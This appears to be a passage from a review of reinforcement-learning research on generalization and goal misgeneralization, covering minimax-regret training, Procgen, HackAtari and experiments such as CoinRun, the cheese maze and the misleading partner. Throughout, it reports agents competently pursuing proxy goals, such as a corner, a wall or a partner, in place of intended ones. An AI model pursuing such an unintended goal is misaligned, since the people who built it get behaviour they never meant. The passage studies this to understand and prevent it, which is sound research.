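where $V$ is the average true return. The proof builds a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing. On the others it can lose at most 1, because returns don't go any higher, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

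If 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02, the proxy policy passes because it loses at most 0.01 on average. The same policy can perform very poorly in deployment. If 95% of levels there are distinguishing and it can lose more than 0.8 on each, its shortfall can exceed 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Raising the share of distinguishing levels rules out some policies that go for the corner, but not all of them. At 2.5%, a policy that loses more than 0.8 on each distinguishing level has an average training loss above 0.02 and no longer passes. A policy that goes for the cheese in half of those levels and the corner in the other half could still pass.

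### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing which levels count. The regret of a policy in a level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return there and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. One can think of it as a game in which an adversary program keeps choosing levels where the agent does much worse than it could. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise regret by choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, even if no one has specified that the corner is the proxy.

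The much stronger theorem for this method guarantees that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore on average over any set of levels. In the example, the shortfall in deployment would be at most 0.02 instead of above 0.76.

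The comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is, because getting within 0.02 of the best average return is much easier than getting within 0.02 of the best return in every level, including the strangest ones. The researchers also prove that a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under all possible mixes of levels only if it meets the minimax-regret condition. Complete protection therefore requires meeting this condition, and the practical question is how close training can get.

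Training on the levels with the highest regret works better here than training on those with the lowest return. An adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes where walls block off the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing return, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

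The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything. If two levels look identical but require opposite moves, no policy can be perfect in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and the bound on the deployment shortfall can grow by up to that amount. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can also stall, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve even though it could still improve on others. They propose a refined objective to deal with this.

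### The method in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the mazes with keys. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then scored the agents on distinguishing levels.

The baseline was domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. It needed a surprisingly large share of distinguishing levels:

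| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization avoided the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so this was goal misgeneralization. With 1% distinguishing levels, an agent in the corner maze gets about two million steps of experience with the cheese elsewhere, which wasn't enough to teach it the intended goal.

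The researchers compared this baseline with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret. In the main experiment, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary maze into one.

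Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. A practical estimate is the highest return any version of the agent has achieved there. To see how much a better estimate would help, the researchers also computed the exact value. In the mazes with keys, this meant checking 21,600 collection orders per level.

In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret learned it in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 1 in 100,000. The adversary found these rare levels and trained the agent on them far more often than random sampling would have.

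Results were weaker with the practical estimate of regret, and in the mazes with keys ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomization. Distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. The best recorded return therefore stays low, which makes the regret look small, and the adversary skips levels it should choose. Even in the corner maze, tests of individual agents with the cheese in 122 different places found squares where some agents failed to go for it.

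Longer training is an alternative, and it should help by reducing the shortfall that training tolerates. In the dish maze, with 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The regret-based methods are slower per step because they play extra levels to estimate regret. A run took about 80 minutes on one GPU, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

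### What the designer still has to supply

The theorem about ordinary training shows that a proxy policy can satisfy the training objective. It doesn't show how often training would produce one, because the proof constructs the policy directly and doesn't establish that PPO would find it. That likelihood depends on inductive bias, as an experiment in the dish maze shows. The cheese and the dish play almost symmetrical roles there, so the researchers biased the network toward the dish by giving it six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, domain randomization was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made the network much more likely to learn to pursue the dish, though the rewards and the levels were the same. The 1% in the table is therefore specific to that setup.

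Minimax-regret training doesn't require the designer to know the proxy, but it does require access to levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. When the training mix contained no such levels, the regret-based methods had none to amplify and also failed. ACCEL learned the intended goal even from that mix when the researchers allowed its edits to move the cheese. But a designer who never considers that the goal's position might vary is unlikely to build a generator that varies it, and for a robot in a real kitchen there is no obvious limit to what might vary.

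The reward also has to be correct in the rare levels where the two goals call for different behavior. In a maze it is, because a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. A reward learned from human comparisons is least reliable in these unusual situations. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a low average error on test data can still lead to a policy with high regret, mainly because optimizing the policy takes it into situations the data hardly covered. The minimax guarantee holds for whatever reward the designer supplies, so if that reward is wrong in the rare levels, an adversary that concentrates on them will train the agent more thoroughly to make the same mistake.

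## Experiments on how much varied training an agent needs

After training on 100,000 mazes, the cheese agent could at least find its way through new ones. Agents trained on only a few levels usually cannot do even this when the level changes.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a small game modeled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The player collects a key and leaves through a door while avoiding monsters. After 60 million steps on a single level, agents scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On the game's four other levels, they averaged −0.37, while an agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 0.04. Agents trained on four of the levels did well on all four but scored only 1.91 on the fifth.

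This result was common. A competition using the same collection of games gave entrants two levels for training and tested their agents on three hidden ones. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) reports that even the best entries did no better than random play on the hidden levels.

### Closing the gap with more levels

Justesen's group also had a program build a new level for every attempt. In *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*, agents that trained only on hard levels never won. Agents that got harder levels after each win and easier ones after each loss later won 57% of hard levels they hadn't seen before, but none of the five levels designed by people. One of those five has a river in its starting row, a layout the program never produced, but the researchers couldn't fully explain the failure on the others. In *Solarfox*, another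 game, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. Practice on generated levels therefore prepares an agent for more levels from the same generator, and only sometimes for levels from elsewhere.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels it takes. They built the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program varies the layout, the artwork and where and when objects appear. For each game, they trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the set. The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on unseen levels:

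$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}V_i(\pi)-\frac{1}{|L'|}\sum_{i\in L'}V_i(\pi)$$

Here $L$ is the set of training levels, $L'$ the set of unseen ones, and $V_i(\pi)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $i$.

In almost all the games, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap. Every agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps, which averaged 2 million steps per level for agents with 100 levels and 2,000 for those with 100,000. Because total experience was the same, the difference in generalization came from the variety of levels.

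In many Procgen games, the score on the training levels also rose once the set of levels passed a certain size, even though a larger set of examples is usually harder for a network to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of levels acting as a curriculum. An agent that learns something general from one level can use it on the next.

The researchers also tested training without variety by having agents play a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next level after each success and starting over after a failure. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be learning the game. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

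Larger networks also learned faster and did better on unseen levels. The researchers doubled and quadrupled the width of a standard image network, which gave it roughly four and sixteen times as many weights. A smaller network that was common in research on Atari games almost completely failed to train.

Variety can also make a game too hard to learn. Balla and colleagues trained agents on pairs of levels from the *Zelda* game for 50 million frames. When a pair contained too many types of monster, none of their algorithms learned a good policy. Agents learned to complete the levels consistently for only one of the pairs tested.

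### Why more levels help

*How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains memorization with a small maze in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. In every level, a trail of pale green squares leads to the goal, but one training level also has a shortcut. An agent that recognizes this level from its first view can learn to take the shortcut. If a new level has the same first view but no shortcut, the agent goes the wrong way. An agent that has learned to follow the trail reaches the goal in both levels.

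A bound that Bertran and colleagues proved in 2020 makes this more precise:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,\mathrm{MI}(L,\pi)}$$

$|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ is the width of the range in which returns can fall. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, which here measures how much the policy depends on the identity of individual training levels. If that dependence stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the largest possible gap. The gap can also shrink without new levels if the policy becomes less dependent on the identity of the existing ones.

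One way to reduce this reliance is to give agents less practice on levels where the critic already predicts the return accurately. Returns differ between levels, so the critic can predict them perfectly only if the network can identify the level. Very accurate predictions are therefore a sign of memorization. Garcin and colleagues trained agents this way on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Compared with choosing levels at random, the method narrowed the generalization gap and improved scores on unseen levels.

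Choosing levels only to minimize mutual information narrowed the gap further, but the method wasn't worthwhile because the agents learned much less during training, which can itself shrink the gap.

Garcin's group also studied methods that generate additional training levels. These reduced memorization more than choosing from a fixed set did, but the generated levels could differ so much from the intended ones that agents learned a different task and did worse on the intended levels. The group's own method generates levels that resemble a set of examples, and its agents achieved 1.25 times the return of the next best method on unseen levels.

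### What later work has done to the gap

Many later studies use a version of Procgen that needs less compute, with 200 easy levels per game and 25 million steps of training. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave agents the last 16 screens instead of one, and a wider network that could detect patterns across time. The average score on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is the best score. But the network that detects patterns across time didn't help PPO, and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect enough informative experience for a better network to use. They measured only how far agents were from the best score, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents memorized less.

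Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found a smaller change through a programming mistake. While removing weights from a network, they shrank one layer to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well. They replaced the large connection at that point with one that averages each feature over the whole image, which makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears. Their largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the standard design, with 35% fewer weights. On easy training levels, a mid-sized version scored only slightly higher than the standard network, so most of its advantage was on unseen levels. Agents still did better on the levels they had trained on.

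The gap itself can be misleading if nobody checks how well random play does. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and compared them with an agent that chose actions at random on the same levels. The clearest case was *Heist*, in which the agent must open locks to reach a gem:

| *Heist* | Training levels | Unseen levels |
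|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

A win is worth 10 points, so the agents won about 30% of unseen levels, about the same as random play. Longer training widened the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels from about 1.5 points to 3.9, but didn't measurably improve scores on unseen levels. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time wasn't the only difference. The agents were weaker than standard ones, but Keshari notes that the original Procgen agents also ended near chance on unseen levels of the easy version of *Heist*.

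How the agent picks its actions can matter even more. It can either sample an action according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. In *Miner*, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when their actions were sampled, about five times the score of random play. The same agents scored 0.60, worse than random play, when they always took the most likely action. One possible reason is that an agent with a slight preference for a useless move will repeat it forever if it always takes the most likely action, while sampling eventually leads it to try another move. Keshari checked the code of eleven earlier Procgen projects that tested agents on unseen levels, and in nine of them the test code did not explicitly set which method to use.

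Another approach is to train agents on practically unlimited levels. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, used Kinetix, which generates two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the usual settings, PPO stopped improving before 10 billion steps and then got worse. The researchers attributed this to each update changing the policy too much based on too little data. They ran over a million copies of the environment at once, nearly all with different puzzles, and collected far more data before each round of updates. Performance then kept improving up to a trillion steps, 5,000 times the length of a full Procgen run.

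The test puzzles came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the result applies only to new levels of a familiar kind. It also doesn't show that agents can learn general skills from fewer levels. Current hardware makes it feasible to train agents on a huge variety of levels if a fast simulator exists, but agents trained on only 200 levels still do better on those levels than on new ones.

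### When an easier game is harder

In an Atari game, an agent meets nearly the same situations each time it plays, much like the fixed sequence in the Procgen experiment. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested how well agents trained on these games play after small changes to them. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. It can recolor objects, stop cars or remove enemies, and most of the changes make the game easier.

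The researchers took agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games and tested them on altered versions without further training. They measured the change in score after subtracting what random play earns in each version:

$$\mathrm{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

$M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play. A change of −100% means the agent has lost all of its advantage over random play.

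IMPALA, a system that trains an agent on experience from many copies of a game at once, lost the least performance of the agents that learned directly from the screen. It still lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games.

For comparison, people practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 more minutes and the altered version for another 15. They improved on 13 of the 15 games. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) The people also had a lifetime of experience with objects and games, which the agents lacked. The table shows scores for PPO and IMPALA on five of the games:

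| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | Improved |
| *Freeway* | All cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | Improved |
| *Boxing* | The player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | Improved |
| *Kangaroo* | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | Improved |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | Got worse |

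The *Pong* result suggests that the agent failed because it had learned to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In training, tracking the paddle works nearly as well as tracking the ball. Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving toward the agent, which should make the game easier. The PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15.

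Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent hadn't revealed the shortcut, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agent were following the game properly. Freezing the opponent's paddle exposed the agent's dependence on it, although some of the drop may have come from the agent never having seen a frozen paddle in training. IMPALA lost only 3 points, so training on ordinary *Pong* doesn't always make an agent depend so heavily on the opponent's movements. The paper describes PPO's network in two ways, which makes it hard to say whether IMPALA's network explains the difference.

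Not every change simplified the game. People also scored lower in the new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze, perhaps because they were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer existed, but their scores fell much less than the agents' did.

Blüml's group also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Color changes hardly affected these agents. One type, which makes decisions with a tree of simple rules, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents did much worse after most changes to how a game works, because an agent that is told where the opponent's paddle is can still rely on it.

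### Few judgments, many steps

All these agents needed a great deal of experience, but not necessarily much human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the two requirements are separate. Their agents never saw the score of the game or task they were learning, only a reward learned from people's choices between one- to two-second clips.

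The reward predictor, the network that learned this reward, scored each moment of a clip. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total predicted rewards in two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

For example, if two clips have totals of 2 and 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking the one with the higher total. As the agent learns, its new behavior provides more clips to compare.

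With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, agents improved substantially on most of the seven Atari games tested, but the *Q\*bert* agent never got past the first level. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

With this method, agents also learned behaviors for which nobody had written a reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, an agent in the racing game *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background still confused it.

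The agents spent much longer playing than people spent judging their behavior. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Each clip lasted 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs covered at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.6% of the agent's experience. The reward predictor supplied the rewards for the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimate that this reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. At that level, five hours of labor at the US minimum wage cost $36 and a day of computing cost $25, so reducing feedback further would have saved little money.

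The predictor also had to generalize. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the predictor never learned about situations that only a better player would reach. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and the same volley went on indefinitely. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because people could judge new behavior as it appeared.

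The number of comparisons for an Atari game is close to the number of coding examples, 6,000, that changed GPT-4o so broadly. The counts aren't equivalent, since a full example contains more information than a choice between two clips, but the amount of human input doesn't seem to be the main difference between the two cases. GPT-4o could already write code, while the Atari agent had to learn to play from scratch. Christiano's agents were also trained and tested on the same games, so the study doesn't show how much varied experience they would have needed to play altered ones.

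### Lost skill or a different goal

A lower score on a new level doesn't show whether an agent lost its skill or was competently pursuing something else. Justesen and colleagues observed that their *Zelda* agents reliably avoided or killed monsters but only sometimes took the key and left through the door. They couldn't tell whether the mazes were too difficult or the agents had "a lack of motivation towards the key and door". The second explanation is plausible because killing monsters also earns points. In the version Balla and colleagues used, each monster was worth 2 points, while the key and the door were worth 1 each.

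The result in *Kangaroo* is similarly ambiguous. The player is a mother kangaroo who must reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, she could walk to the joey safely, yet the agents scored almost nothing. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents prioritized killing enemies over rescuing the joey. If so, the agents had learned the wrong goal and could no longer pursue it once the enemies were gone. But the scores could be just as low if the agents had memorized a route among the monkeys and lost their way without them.

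The cheese agent's reward alone would have left the same doubt, which Langosco's group settled by watching where the mouse went.

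## Experiments on which goal an agent learns

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers train it on levels where two goals earn the same reward, then test it on levels where the goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues ran four such experiments, including the cheese maze. All four used PPO and modified Procgen games, and the agents stayed competent on the test levels in each.

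### The coin at the end of the level

In *CoinRun*, the agent starts at the left edge of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The score alone would not have shown this, because the way to the end of a level often leads through the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right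 wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

For a cleaner check, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents with a different algorithm, V-MPO, using ten random seeds, and then made the coin invisible. The agents' average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so they had been running into coins by accident.

When Langosco's group placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents missed it much less often in testing. Randomizing its position in a larger share of levels reduced misses further. Shah's group instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every training level, and their agents went for coins anywhere in the level.

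In the cheese maze, Langosco's group let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner during training. The agent still relied on the corner unless the region was quite large, presumably because an agent that heads there ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward.

### What the actor and the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues checked what the critic, the part of PPO that estimates the return, had learned in *CoinRun* by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

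The critic seemed to assign high value to the wall at the end, so the researchers made that wall permeable. If the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned the same goal as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it. Instead, the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being next to the wall.

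This mismatch is possible because the critic affects the actor only during training. On the training levels, moving right always brought the agent closer to the wall, and the level ended when it got the coin at the wall, so the actor never had to learn to stop.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs that an agent detects when the coin is out of place. They let a *CoinRun* agent trained with PPO hand control to an expert agent whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It rarely handed over control when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. Most handovers came at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. In training, the level had always ended there, so the agent had little experience of standing at the wall while the level continued. Handing over control at random moments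 worked significantly better.

Trinh's group then trained two helper networks to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that received the screen image called the expert in 11.4% of time steps with a coin present and never without one. The helper that received only the agent's internal features called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent was not choosing the wall over the coin. This evidence is indirect, since the second helper might have failed to use information about the coin that was present in the features.

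### Color, shape and keys

Langosco's group also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned the color of its target rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a weakness in this result. The software shrinks the game's image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear in about half of them and the gem in only about 20%. So in many trials, the agent may have gone to the only object visible in its input.

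The researchers rebuilt the experiment in 5-by-5 mazes where both objects remained visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for random play. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted a rate of 80% as full preference.

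The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

The reason seems to lie in how computers store color. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. On a black background, the objects look like this to the agent:

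| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favors one over the other. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes for the gem instead. It can see both a green line and the gem, and may pick the line because its shape is familiar. An agent that relies on the red channel should do the opposite, choosing the gem over a green line but possibly a red line over the gem. The apparent general preference for color over shape therefore depends partly on which channel the agent happens to use.

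This explanation is incomplete. In 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between red and green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line, which is visible in only one color channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to generalize correctly, but the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers don't know why.

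To look for rare cases, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random play when the lines were pure red, green or blue. If one agent in 512 behaves unusually, a researcher who trains ten agents has a 98% chance of missing it. Most experiments in this field train about ten agents or fewer.

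The remaining experiment by Langosco's group rewarded the agent only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen. It seems to have learned to go toward anything that looks like a key, whether or not it can be picked up.

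### Changes the agent brings about itself

In these experiments, the researchers changed the levels, but Shah and colleagues show that an agent can also create an unfamiliar situation through its own success. In their *Monster Gridworld*, the agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster hits an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

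One set of agents trained on 25-step episodes, for at least 3 billion steps in total, and was then tested on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all five monsters, and shields are then worthless. The agents trained on short episodes still kept collecting shields, and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

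The agents trained on shorter episodes still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Their training had contained evidence against that preference, since apples earned reward and shields never did. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw enough of the period without monsters to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

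The tree-chopping agent from the earlier discussion of simple goals is also from Shah's group. It learns continuously in a world that never resets. With $n$ trees standing, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r(n)=\max\left(10^{-6},\ 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

This is about 0.24 with six trees and 0.09 with one. With none, it is one in a million.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut anything, so there were usually ten trees, the maximum. During this period, getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". It then became good enough to clear the trees from most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave the last trees standing. In a version where trees never regrow once all are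 gone, the agent never recovered, because the environment could no longer provide reward.

### The misleading partner

Shah's group designed most of its examples to produce the wrong goal, but found one example in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. That agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and must visit five colored spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order is sometimes present and may vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone.

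The researchers tested the agent with an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it around the course, collecting one penalty after another, and ended with a clearly negative total. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, so the agent's skill made the result worse. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of skill.

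The agent receives its past reward as part of its input, so it had information that something was wrong. But that input doesn't change the network's weights during a test. The agent would have had to learn in training to abandon a partner after a penalty, and the partner was always right then. The agent's developers had also trained its network to predict where the partner was. They didn't reward the agent for following the partner, but the prediction task may have made the partner an especially easy cue to use.

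### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

Anyone watching the partner experiment can tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. To make the difference precise, Langosco's group used a test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). *Agents and Devices* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can describe the same system either mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals. People find the mechanical description more useful for planets and the description in terms of beliefs and goals more useful for animals.

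When Langosco's group tried the test on scripted paths, the goal description had the agent move toward a goal that could be any square of the grid. The device description used a fixed table that gives a move for each kind of square the agent might be facing (empty, wall, start or goal). Both descriptions allowed some random moves.

If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that a path $\tau$ has a goal behind it is

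$$P(\mathrm{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,L_{\mathrm{agt}}-L_{\mathrm{dev}}}}$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the path. A lower $L$ means a better fit.

| Scripted path | $L$ with a goal | $L$ as a device | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
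| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A path to the goal's old location is about 8 million times more probable under the goal description than under the device description, since $e^{30-14.1}$ is about 8 million. The two descriptions are much closer for the wandering path, which has up to 50 random moves in four directions. Fifty such moves have an $L$ of 50 × log 4, or about 69, so the device description fits no better than chance, and the goal description fits slightly worse. The test shows which description fits better, even when neither fits well.

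The answer also depends on which devices, or rules without a goal, the researchers allow. For example, the rule "if you face an open square, move right; if you face a wall, move up" takes an agent to the upper right corner of an empty room and keeps it there. In a maze, an agent following this rule would soon get stuck in a dead end. A mouse that reaches the corner of many different mazes is therefore better evidence of a goal than a *CoinRun* agent that keeps moving right, since a script without any goal got nearly as many coins as the trained agent.

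Shah's group uses a looser definition that applies to any learning system. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. Misgeneralization requires behavior that is consistent with some unintended goal but not with the intended one. Unlike Langosco's definition, this one also requires that the model be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would let it do the task well. The group calls this account of capability provisional.

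Another way to rule out lost skill is to make the test easier than training. Blüml and colleagues argue that when an agent fails at a harder version of its task, it may simply have adapted poorly. In *CoinRun*, a coin in the middle of a level is closer than one at the end, so the agent's failure to collect it can't be explained by the coin being harder to reach. In Blüml and colleagues' own Atari tests, however, many agents lost so much of their skill that the easier versions alone weren't enough to determine which goal they had learned.

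### Is the goal only a description?

Both research groups accept much of the objection that these agents have no goals, and that the *CoinRun* agent has only learned a habit of moving right, which people describe as "wanting to reach the end." Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for behavior that appears to optimize something and don't claim to have found an optimization process inside the network. Shah and colleagues write that their definition doesn't require an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

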